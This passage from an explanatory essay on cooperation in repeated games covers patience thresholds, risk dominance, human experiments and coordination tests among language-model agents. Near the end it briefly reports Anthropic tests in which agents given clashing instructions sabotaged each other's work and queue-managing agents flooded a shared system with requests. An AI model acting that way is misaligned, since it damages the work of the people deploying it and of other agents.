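The same formula covers a public good. Suppose each of n people has one unit to keep or put in a pot, and every unit in the pot pays m to each person. If everyone contributes, each gets mn. Someone who keeps the unit gets 1 + m(n − 1) once. If the others then stop contributing for good, that person gets 1 in every later round. Using these three amounts as R, T and P gives

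δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(n − 1)).

With four people and m = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. In the four-person game described earlier, the pot doubled and m was 0.5, so the threshold is only 1/3.

The effect of group size on the threshold depends on the good. If m stays at 0.4 while the group grows from four to eight, the threshold falls to 0.21, because everyone has more to lose when contributions stop. A flood barrier is roughly like this, since an extra household behind it doesn't reduce the others' protection. If the pot always doubles and more people share it, m shrinks and the threshold rises, but only from 0.33 with four people to 0.47 with twenty. The threshold for price-fixing rises faster as firms are added. In the market Ivaldi and colleagues analyse, n firms need a δ of at least 1 − 1/n, because a firm that undercuts the others takes all their customers. The threshold is 0.67 for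 three firms and 0.9 for ten.

These figures make cooperation in large groups look easier than it is. They assume that everyone notices a single defection and then stops contributing, which hurts the honest members as much as the cheat. They also assume that each person is sure from the start that all the others will contribute.

### One-sided trust

In the trust game, only Ben has to care about the future, and the same method gives the minimum δ he needs. If he returns 15 of the 30 he receives each time, he keeps 15 per round. If he keeps all 30, Ana never sends money again and he gets nothing more. Returning 15 is at least as good for him as keeping everything if 15 / (1 − δ) ≥ 30, so he needs a δ of at least 0.5.

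The more Ben has to return, the more patient he has to be. If he returns x out of 30, his δ must be at least x/30. Returning 10, which leaves Ana no better off than if she had kept her money, requires a δ of at least 1/3, and returning 20 requires at least 2/3. So an impatient partner may keep to a bargain that favours him but not to a fair one.

When both sides are tempted to cheat but one has more to gain, the arrangement depends particularly on that side's patience. Ivaldi and colleagues show that, in a two-firm cartel with unequal market shares, a firm with a share of s needs a δ of at least 1 − s. The smaller firm needs more patience because it gains more customers by undercutting and has less to lose afterwards. If its share is 20%, it needs a δ of at least 0.8, while its rival needs only 0.2.

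### The stag hunt inside the dilemma

Even very patient flatmates may end up with a dirty kitchen. The threshold is how patient Ana must be to keep cleaning if she is sure that Ben is playing grim trigger. If he might be someone who never cleans, she risks doing all the work in the first week before she finds out.

Suppose each of them picks one of two strategies for the whole relationship, either grim trigger or always skipping. At δ = 0.75, these are the values of the whole relationship to Ana and Ben:

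| | Ben plays grim trigger | Ben always skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana plays grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Ana always skips** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt. If Ben plays grim trigger, Ana does best to play it too, since she gets 12 rather than 8. If Ben always skips, she does best to always skip too, since she gets 4 rather than 3. Because they are patient, neither gains by cheating a cooperator, but each still has reason to worry that the other will always skip.

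Game theorists use an idea called risk dominance to measure how serious this fear is. A choice is risk dominant if it does better than the alternative when the other party is equally likely to choose either one. Here, grim trigger gives Ana an average of (12 + 3) / 2 = 7.5 and skipping gives her (8 + 4) / 2 = 6, so grim trigger is risk dominant. In general, the condition is

R / (1 − δ) + S + δP / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ) + P / (1 − δ).

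The terms δP / (1 − δ) cancel. Multiplying what remains by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T + P − S − R) / (T − S).

For the kitchen, this is 3/5 = 0.6, compared with a basic threshold of 0.5. We can also work out how confident Ana must be that Ben is playing grim trigger before she does better by playing it herself.

| δ | Confidence that Ana needs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
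| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

Patience above the minimum is therefore useful, because it makes the loss from a failed attempt at cooperation small relative to the gain from a successful one. A pair at δ = 0.5 could cooperate only if they had no doubts about each other, whereas at δ = 0.9 a small chance that the other will cooperate is enough to make it worth trying.

The stricter risk-dominance threshold, unlike the basic one, depends on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If cleaning alone left Ana with −15 instead of 0, the basic threshold would still be 0.5, but the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 0.9. One experiment in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey used equivalent payoffs and a 0.75 chance of another round. Cooperation was very low, even though it could have been stable.

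Doubt about whether others will cooperate is a bigger obstacle in groups. Kawamura and Tse (2021), in *Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction*, used a four-person public-goods game with m = 0.5. Its basic threshold is 1/3, but they calculate a risk-dominance threshold of 0.8. The gap is wide because, if each of the other three players is equally likely to cooperate or defect, all three cooperate only one time in eight. In their experiment, people who did better on a reasoning test cooperated more than others when δ was at least 0.8, but less when it was lower.

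### What people do

Experiments show that both thresholds matter, but people can still cooperate rather little even when both are met. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, with a new randomly chosen partner for every game. The researchers kept T, P and S at 50, 25 and 12, and varied R and the chance of another round. In the table, "confidence needed" is how sure a player has to be that the partner will play grim trigger before playing it too becomes worthwhile.

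| R | Basic threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | δ | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.5 | Never pays | 10% |
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 72% | 19% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 38% | 39% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 16% | 85% |

The fifth row is the most surprising, because cooperation started at 57% in the first game and averaged only 39% over all games. Cheating gained a player only 2 units on top of 48, and δ was more than six times the basic threshold and well above the stricter one. When the researchers fitted a model of how each student learned and simulated 1,000 games, cooperation stayed at around 40%. One possible reason is that cooperating was worthwhile only if a player was at least 38% confident that their partner would cooperate, and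 about that share of partners did. Cooperating and defecting were then about equally good, so players had little reason to change.

Cooperation rates in the other groups moved further apart as players gained experience. Where cooperation could not be stable, it fell from 29% in the earliest games to 5.5% in later ones. Where it could be stable but was not risk dominant, it fell from 31% to 22%. Where it was risk dominant, it rose from 47% to 71%.

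Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the basic threshold with two games. Both had T = 100 and S = 10. The first had R = 75 and P = 45, for a threshold of 0.45, and the second had R = 65 and P = 35, for a threshold of 0.54. With a 0.5 chance of another round, both players cooperated in almost 19% of rounds in the first game and under 3% in the second. The small change in payoffs mattered as the theory predicts, although 19% is far from steady cooperation.

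Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. The next table shows first-round cooperation, estimated by fitting a statistical model to these data. The estimates are for payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the basic threshold is 0.33 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.5.

| Games played so far, including this one | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
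|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of another round, but experienced players respond strongly. This explains why repetition appeared to do almost nothing for cooperation in two early studies, where people played only one game under each set of conditions. Experience seems to work partly by changing what people expect of their partners. People whose last partner began by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of their next game, which was usually with someone else.

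Across the pooled experiments, cooperation in the seventh game averaged 14% where it could not be stable and 49% where it could. It averaged 16% where δ was below the risk-dominance threshold and 56% where δ was above it. The thresholds therefore predict where cooperation will fail better than where it will succeed. Cooperation was high only where δ was well above both thresholds, or where players needed very little confidence in their partner.

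### Taking away the doubt

If people hold back because they fear the other's choice, those less prone to that fear should cooperate more. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who hunt the stag in a simple stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A stag hunter cannot gain by cheating, so the link suggests that willingness to rely on a partner matters in both games. Earlier researchers had found few personal traits that reliably predicted who would try to cooperate. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players to predict their partners' moves. The predictions were generally accurate, but players' beliefs about their partners' overall strategies varied a lot.

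Talking can remove much of the players' doubt about whether others will cooperate, but it can't make up for a lack of patience. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) studied a repeated game in which ongoing cooperation was below 1% when the players could not communicate. When they could exchange free-form messages beforehand, 95% began by cooperating and ongoing cooperation was 80%. When the researchers reduced the weight of the future until cooperation was only barely an equilibrium, messages no longer led to successful cooperation. Agents that gave the future no weight would defect in a prisoner's dilemma whatever they had promised each other.

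In *Facing the Grim Truth* (2026), Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko removed all doubt about the partner's strategy by replacing the partner with a computer. They told each participant that the computer would play grim trigger and explained what that meant. The payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15, so the threshold was (120 − 75) / (120 − 30) = 0.5. Since participants knew the computer's strategy, the best plan was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below. The 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ.

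Among the students, first-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Duffy and colleagues estimate from Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data that, even after 25 games with human partners, it would rise only from 16% to 63%. Removing the doubt made people respond more strongly to δ. The rise was smaller among the online workers, from 26% to 74%.

Still, only two students and one online worker chose correctly in every round. At δ = 0.4, more than half of each group cooperated in the first round, although defecting was better. About half of the participants cooperated at least once after their own defection had made the computer defect for good, which could only lose them money. Some began by cooperating and then defected when they guessed that a game was about to end, even though the chance of another round never changed. Such guessing is another possible explanation for the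 defections after mutual cooperation that Proto and colleagues treated as slips.

The researchers think that many participants paid too little attention to the details of the game and fell back on habits from outside the laboratory. In line with this, people who reported being more patient in general were more likely to begin by cooperating, but only among those who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning. Personal patience should have made little difference, because δ was the chance of another round and the games were short. So some people's own patience appears to affect their choices even in experiments that control δ.

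### Cooperation with little or no future

Some people cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even though a purely self-interested player never should. In the fourfold rise mentioned earlier, from Dal Bó's experiment, cooperation went from 9% in one-off games to 38% in games with a 0.75 chance of another round.

Dal Bó also ran games with a known number of rounds, chosen to match the average length of the games with a random end. In the last round of these games, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-off games. They also cooperated less in the first round than people who faced a random end, so they seem to have looked ahead to the last round. Expecting at each meeting that there may be another therefore helps people cooperate, and a long series of meetings is not enough without that expectation.

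Some of the remaining cooperation is probably error. According to the fitted model, almost half of the beginners in the pooled data would cooperate at δ = 0.105, but only 20% of those playing their fifteenth game would. The robot experiment also suggests error. The students who cooperated with a computer at δ = 0.1 were unlikely to be doing so out of kindness, and their 9.5% cooperation rate is close to the rate in Dal Bó's one-off games between people. This comparison is rough because the payoffs and participants differed.

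But cooperation in one-off games isn't always so rare, even when a lot of money is at stake. In the television show *Friend or Foe*, two contestants built up a sum of money by answering questions and then each secretly chose "friend" or "foe". Two friends split the money, a foe paired with a friend took it all, and two foes got nothing. In *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games*, Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White found that almost half of the contestants chose "friend", both when the stakes were $200 and when they were more than $10,000.

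Cooperating was less risky on the show than in the kitchen, because P and S were both zero. A contestant whose opponent chose "foe" got nothing either way, so choosing "friend" cost something only if the opponent also chose "friend", and then it cost half of the money. Expectations still made a large difference. Contestants who had been able to watch earlier episodes chose "friend" if they had reason to expect the same from their opponent, and "foe" otherwise. Some groups, such as pairs of women, kept cooperating on this basis, but most of the others won far less.

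## Conventions, shared goals and spot trades: cooperation that needs no future

Ana and Ben need a future to keep their kitchen clean, but not to drive on the same side of the road, carry a sofa upstairs together or swap a book for a record on the spot. In each of these last three cases, anyone who breaks the plan is immediately worse off. Even an agent that gave no weight to the future would therefore cooperate, as long as it expected the others to do their part. Much of the difficulty is that people and AI agents often lack that expectation.

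### Conventions

*Convention* (1969), by the philosopher David Lewis, gives the best-known account of conventions. One of its examples is a telephone call that gets cut off. If both people ring back, each finds the line busy, and if both wait, nobody rings. They don't much mind who rings, as long as exactly one of them does. Suppose the local custom is that the original caller rings back, and that resuming the call is worth 1 to each person. A caller who waits instead gets 0, and so does a receiver who rings. The temptation, or gain from breaking the custom, is therefore −1 for each person, so the custom holds even when the future counts for nothing (δ = 0).

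Lewis defines a convention without referring to later rounds. On his account, a regular pattern of behaviour is a convention when everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if the others do. Everyone must know these facts and know that the others know them. There must also be another pattern that could have done the same job, which is why conventions seem arbitrary.

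Lewis's requirement is stricter than Nash equilibrium. In a convention, nobody would be better off if any one person, themselves included, acted differently. Both flatmates skipping the cleaning is a Nash equilibrium but not a convention, because Ana would gain if Ben alone started to clean (5 instead of 1). The caller, by contrast, wants the receiver to follow the custom as much as she wants to follow it herself. People who share a convention therefore have a reason to make their own behaviour predictable and to correct newcomers, and they don't need threats.

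Conventions depend more on the past than on the future. People who have seen callers ring back after a dropped call expect it to happen again, and that expectation is reason enough to wait by the phone. An agent with a good memory could join in easily even if it didn't care about the future, while one with no memory and no instructions would struggle.

People can gain by breaking some of the customs they call conventions. Someone who jumps a queue reaches the counter sooner, so queueing needs other support, such as conscience or the anger of the people behind.

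### Language models settling on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether AI agents can establish a convention with nobody in charge. They set up populations of 24 copies of a language model and repeatedly picked two at random to play a game. Each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents didn't know they belonged to a population. Each had a record of its own last five encounters and an instruction to maximise its own points.

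At first the agents rarely matched. But in populations of Meta's Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, everyone was using the same name by about round 15 (rounds are longer in larger populations). The older Llama 2 took more rounds. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations that chose from all 26 letters.

Once everyone uses the same name, an agent that picks a different one loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, so its temptation is −150. Agreeing on a name didn't seem to take much foresight either. In a version with only two names, Llama 3.1 agents almost always kept a name that had just worked (99.4% of the time) and dropped one that had just failed (97.3%). A simple mathematical model in which agents guess the next name from the past plays they remember fits what happened well.

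These agents weren't myopic, since their instructions concerned their accumulated points. But when partners are drawn at random, an agent's choice has little effect on what its later partners do. The name that earns the most points now is therefore nearly always the one that earns the most in the long run, so a myopic agent would choose it too.

Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly the conventions held by adding agents that always used a different name. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned one of their two possible conventions even when no such agents were added. The temptation test assumes that agents choose what benefits them most, but language models that sometimes choose otherwise can drift out of a convention even if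 none of them gains by leaving it. Patience can help when agents are deliberately trying to leave a bad convention.

### Teams with one goal

In a common-payoff team, every member receives the same payoff from any given outcome. When the team's choices give it the highest possible payoff, no member can do better by changing its own choice. Nobody's temptation is above zero, so the best plan holds at δ = 0. Unlike in the public-goods game, this stays true however large the team is.

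Members of human teams seldom have identical payoffs, because each bears the tiredness and boredom of their own work. An AI agent may have no private burdens of this kind, although a developer creates one by penalising it for using computing time. Identical payoffs aren't necessary, however. In aligned-interest teamwork, the members rank the possible outcomes in the same order and know which outcome each choice leads to, so nobody is tempted to depart from the choices that lead to the outcome they all rank first.

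Such a team can still do badly if it lacks information. Suppose two robots have to load whichever of two crates is due today. They score 10 each if they lift the right crate together and 0 otherwise, but only the first robot can read the labels. If it can't pass on what it reads, they will lift the right crate half the time at best, for an average of 5. If it can send a message, they score 10 every time. The second robot can believe the message because a lie would lower both robots' scores equally.

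The team may instead lack a common plan. Suppose either crate will do, but the robots must lift the same one and cannot talk. If each picks at random, they choose the same crate half the time and again average 5. Any rule they both know, such as "left crate first", raises the average to 10. A message recovered the missing points in the earlier case and a rule does so here, and robots with δ = 0 would make full use of both. Such robots would break a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but they have no reason to break one to a teammate who shares their goal.

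### Trades that leave nothing to cheat on

A trade becomes risky when one side has delivered and the other has not. Two people who swap goods hand to hand avoid this risk because both deliver at the same time. In the earlier example, where each side gave up an item worth 3 to it for one worth 5, mailing the goods instead of swapping them by hand raised the temptation from −2 to 3.

A third party can make a trade by mail as safe as a swap on the spot. Suppose both sides send their goods to a middleman, who forwards them only when both parcels have arrived and otherwise returns whatever came. Someone who holds back an item now receives nothing, so the temptation falls from 3 to −2. The middleman could keep both parcels, but the law or the hope of further business usually prevents this. The trade therefore still relies on somebody who cares about the future, though one patient middleman can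 serve thousands of traders who don't.

For an agent with δ = 0, the guarantee must also be worth something immediately. If the goods arrive next week and the agent counts only today's payoffs, it sees a cost of 3 and no benefit, however reliable the middleman is. It will trade only if it gets credit on the day it makes the deal, for instance because its owner scores it on confirmed purchases.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market of this kind. In December 2025, the company gave 69 of its employees a budget of $100 each, and its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then spent a week posting offers, haggling and closing deals on an office messaging system, without consulting the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods that included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

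Anthropic promised participants beforehand that they could carry out the exchanges their agents agreed to. It also handled the money, giving each person a gift card afterwards for $100 plus the value of anything they had sold, minus the value of anything they had bought. The employees met to hand over the goods. An agent therefore could not take the money and keep the goods.

The traders were also colleagues who would keep seeing each other at work, and at least one of them told Claude it was important to seem nice and not a haggler. The market shows that AI agents can find trades and agree on terms when someone else handles delivery, but not how strangers' agents would behave without a guarantor.

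Even in a guaranteed trade, a seller can cheat by hiding a defect that the buyer will discover only later. A hand-to-hand swap prevents this only if the buyer can inspect the goods. One item in the market was a lab-grown ruby, which few buyers could judge by eye.

The gains may also be uneven. In parallel runs that didn't lead to real exchanges, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. On average, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Both sides may still have preferred these deals to no deal, and a spot trade is stable as long as they do.

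### Stag hunts that fail

People often fail to reach an outcome that would be stable and better for all of them. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, studied this with 16 versions of the stag hunt. Players got 90 points each if both hunted the stag and 60 each if both hunted hares. The versions differed in the two players' payoffs when one hunted the stag and the other hunted a hare. In the main sessions, students played all 16 versions in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round.

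The table shows six of the versions. "Confidence needed" is how sure a player must be that the partner will hunt the stag for hunting the stag too to be the better choice.

| Hare while the other hunts stag | Stag alone | Temptation | Confidence needed | Chose stag, first round | Chose stag, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | −5 | 91% | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | −5 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
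| 45 | 20 | −45 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 30 | −45 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | −65 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 25 | 40 | −65 | 24% | 84% | 97% |

In all of these games, a player whose partner hunted the stag could not gain by deserting, yet the share of players who hunted it in the last round ranged from 9% to 97%. In the first row, hunting the stag gains a player 5 points if the partner does the same and loses 50 if the partner doesn't. Many students tried it at first, but stopped after meeting partners who had not. In two of the earlier stag-hunt experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues reanalysed, nobody was hunting the stag by the eighth round.

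Payoffs alone don't determine whether players hunt the stag. In the game in the fifth row, the share hunting the stag rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. When other students played just one of the games, with no others on the screen, many more of them hunted the stag.

A higher δ would lower the confidence that players need to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a stag hunt with a new partner every round has no δ to raise, so the players need some other reason to expect the better outcome.

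### Language models in coordination games

Early tests suggested that language models were also poor at coordination. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play many ten-round, two-player games. All five earned a larger share of the points available to them in prisoner's dilemma-type games than in the family that includes the battle of the sexes. GPT-4, which did best, earned 87% in the first type and 80% in the second.

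The scores measure each player's own points, so they aren't evidence that the models cooperated better in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 got many of its points by defecting, and if a partner defected once, it never cooperated with that partner again.

In the battle of the sexes game, a player got 10 points if both players chose that player's favourite option, 7 if both chose the other option, and nothing if their choices differed. People who play this game repeatedly often alternate between the two options, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that did the same. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time and matched the program in only half of the rounds. It averaged 5 points a round, but would have averaged 8.5 by following the program's pattern.

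Impatience doesn't explain this failure. Asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 was right from the fifth round on. An agent that cared only about the present round and acted on that prediction would have matched every time, because 7 points are better than none. If anything, a patient player has more reason to insist on its favourite, hoping the other will give in. GPT-4 coordinated better when the researchers had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

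Akata and colleagues first reported these problems in May 2023, and some later models have done better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 agents coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated battle of the sexes, while GPT-4o pairs coordinated moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B pairs remained largely uncoordinated. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports a harder test, in which two copies of a model played once and could not communicate. In most types of two-player game, several openly available models did better than the Nash equilibrium they would reach as independent players, but they did worse in the battle of the sexes.

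*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the widest comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games. Coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, while cooperation rates in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The wider spread in cooperation makes sense if a model's disposition matters most where it could gain by cheating. But the coordination games include matching pennies, in which one player wins by *failing* to match, so the average coordination rate is hard to interpret. The strongest models also played against fixed programs, with one trial per combination, so their results provide little evidence about how well they coordinate with each other.

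Some smaller models fail to cooperate consistently even when cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of agents played ten rounds of Harmony, a game of this kind, without exchanging messages. In 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen agents, both players switched between cooperating and not cooperating after every round. In about a quarter of those pairs, they switched out of step, so only one player cooperated in each round.

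Copies of one model do better than people when they need to give the same answer, but worse when they need to give different ones. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), copies that needed to give the same answer matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people.

### Teams of AI agents at work

Real projects require more of a team than choosing the same letter does. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes August 2026 tests in which groups of agents worked on larger tasks. In one, 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They had the same instructions and a shared forum, and they reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid.

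The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Anthropic also ran agents that worked independently, and these found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three.

Most of this gap may have little to do with teamwork. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core parts of each project, and about half of the group's finds were outside them. On the core code alone, the two methods look about equally productive per token. The group still benefited from deciding for itself where to look, and its members built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so running both would have uncovered more than running either one alone.

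Searching for flaws is also forgiving, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic therefore gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a computer game. The agents submitted changes to a shared body of code, and somebody had to merge these into the main version. In groups of 80, agents running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 merge requests respectively but completed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned the requests.

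Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got their changes merged. All the teams produced poor games. Anthropic also tried assigning roles or putting one agent in charge, but this made little difference. Evidently, these teams needed each agent to keep track of what the others were doing, in addition to having a plan.

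Similar agents can also get in each other's way by thinking alike. In an early version of the test, 18 of 30 agents each created a separate line of work and named it "mvp-game-loop". None of them gained by sharing a name, but they had no rule for choosing different ones.

In a third test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and these together pointed to the better one. The agents voted after a discussion. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent that had all the facts chose it nearly every time.

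These agents had nothing to gain by hiding what they knew, yet some never mentioned the decisive facts, and others gave way once a majority had formed, as people in similar experiments tend to do. They did far worse than the robots with the crates could do with one honest message. Agents also need to recognise which of their facts matter and to give due weight to a lone dissenter.

### One owner, separate goals

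Whether agents with the same owner form a common-payoff team depends on what each agent pursues. The owner may have given them different goals without intending any conflict.

Suppose a company runs two agents with the same payoffs as in the kitchen and receives the sum. If it rewards each agent with the total, each counts the other's results as heavily as its own (α = 1), and both cooperate at δ = 0. If it rewards each agent only for its own results, each again faces the temptation of 2, and they need a future to cooperate, even though they work for the same company.

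Another of Anthropic's tests resembles the second arrangement. Several agents managed queues of jobs for a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they sent requests as often as 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. If only one agent had held back, the others would probably just have gotten in first.

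Clashing instructions can have a similar effect. When Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, the agents began to sabotage each other's work.

An owner can often remove its agents' temptation to defect by rewarding them all for the joint result. But a shared reward makes it harder to tell during training which agent's behaviour helped, and the difficulty grows with the size of the team. Developers who reward agents separately to avoid this problem may bring back the temptation, and with it the need for patience.

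## Where patience matters although nobody is tempted to cheat

Even two agents that share a reward may need patience if the result takes a long time to arrive, or if they have settled into a habit that is worse for both than an alternative. Patience also helps parties with different preferences take turns. Dividing games only into prisoner's dilemmas and coordination games would wrongly class all of these cases as cooperation that does not need patience.

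### Taking turns

Suppose Ana and Ben go out every Saturday. Ana prefers films and Ben prefers concerts. An evening together is worth 3 to the one who gets their favourite and 1 to the other, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either. Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes, and the obvious fair plan is to alternate between films and concerts.

Alternating is an equilibrium at any δ. On a film night, Ben gets 1 by coming along and 0 by going to a concert alone, so he comes along even if he gives next Saturday no weight. But the less patient they are, the more it matters who chooses first. If Ana does, her evenings are worth 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on, and Ben's 1, 3, 1, 3 and so on. Her total is (3 + δ) / (1 − δ²) and his is (1 + 3δ) / (1 − δ²), so he gets (1 + 3δ) / (3 + δ) of what she gets.

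| δ | Total for whoever chooses first | Total for the other | The other's total as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 95% |

An impatient pair has much more to argue about than a patient one, and if both people insist on their favourite, they spend the evening apart.

Neither Ben nor Ana ever gains by wasting an evening to choose first the following week. If Ben gives way tonight, he gets 1 now and his concert next Saturday. If he holds out tonight and Ana gives way next Saturday, he gets 0 now and the same evenings from next Saturday on. Holding out makes sense for him only if Ana might give way tonight.

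If they can't talk, they may have to leave it to chance. *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2003) studies a strategy in which players choose at random until they reach a turn-taking path. In the Saturday example, suppose Ana and Ben randomise until they end up together and alternate after that. In equilibrium, each insists 75% of the time at δ = 0 and 57% of the time at δ = 0.9. They fail to meet on 62.5% of first evenings at δ = 0 and 51% at δ = 0.9. Patience therefore doesn't prevent many failures here, but it makes each one matter less to the total payoff.

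A coin toss would help both pairs much more. The loser still prefers 1 to 0, so has a reason to accept the result even at δ = 0.

### When one partner is more patient

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested turn-taking with 204 participants at Princeton. Each person played ten repeated games, with a new partner each time. In every round, if the partners' choices matched, one got 6 and the other got 1, and which player got 6 depended on the choice they matched on. If their choices didn't match, both got nothing. Partners could chat freely before each game.

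The researchers gave each player a separate chance of continuing after every round, so two partners could have different values of δ. Pairs played in blocks of 12 rounds and learned only afterwards which rounds had counted for each player. The table shows the last five games. The first-round and overall failure rates come from the experiment's *Online Appendix* (2024).

| The two players' δ | Failed to match in round 1 | Failed at least once in 12 rounds | Took turns throughout | One had the 6 early, the other from then on |
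|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 14.0% | 21.2% | 53% | 19% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.7% | 8.2% | 91% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 7.0% | 23.8% | 39% | 22% |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 1.8% | 4.9% | 1% | 93% |

Pairs of impatient players failed to match in the first round about eight times as often as pairs of patient players. One in ten conversations between impatient players ended without an agreement, compared with one in fifty between patient players. One participant reported trying to get the 6 in every opening round. This worked in eight games out of ten, and in the other two, neither player got anything.

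A small difference in patience gave pairs a way to settle who went first. When the two players' patience values were 0.3 and 0.4, over 99% of conversations reached an agreement, and most of the pairs that planned to alternate let the less patient player begin. First-round failures were half as common as among equally impatient pairs, but the evidence for this effect is weak. Over all ten games, the two first-round failure rates were almost the same (12.6% and 11.7%), and the difference in patience didn't reduce failures over the whole block.

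A large difference in patience let partners trade early rounds for later ones. Suppose a player with δ = 0.3 and a player with δ = 0.9 take turns getting the 6, starting with the impatient player. The game is then worth 6.9 to the impatient player and 33.7 to the patient one. If the impatient player instead gets the 6 for the first two rounds and the patient player gets it from then on, the values are 7.9 and 50.5, so both are better off. Nearly all pairs made this kind of trade, usually switching after three rounds instead of two. Agranov and colleagues saw nobody in these pairs break such an agreement. Once the impatient player's turn is over, that player still does better by matching for 1 than by insisting and getting 0.

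A short-sighted agent may therefore be an easy partner for a patient one. Two short-sighted agents are more likely to have trouble, though 86% of such pairs still matched in the first round. But these people could talk beforehand, and the lowest δ was 0.3. At δ = 0, whoever went second would place no value on the promise of a later turn.

### Leaving a bad convention

Two agents that exchange files may be stuck with an old format when a better one exists. Suppose each agent gets 2 per round if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if they use different formats. Both formats are stable, since an agent that switches alone drops to 0.

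Suppose one agent switches anyway, and the other follows one round later. The leader gets 0 now and 2 in every later round, which is worth 2δ / (1 − δ). Staying with the old format is worth 1 / (1 − δ). Switching is therefore at least as good for the leader if δ is at least 0.5.

If the other agent takes k rounds to follow, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. The leader then needs a δ of 0.71 for a delay of two rounds, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten. In a large population, where one agent's switch barely affects anyone else, even a very patient agent may have no reason to go first.

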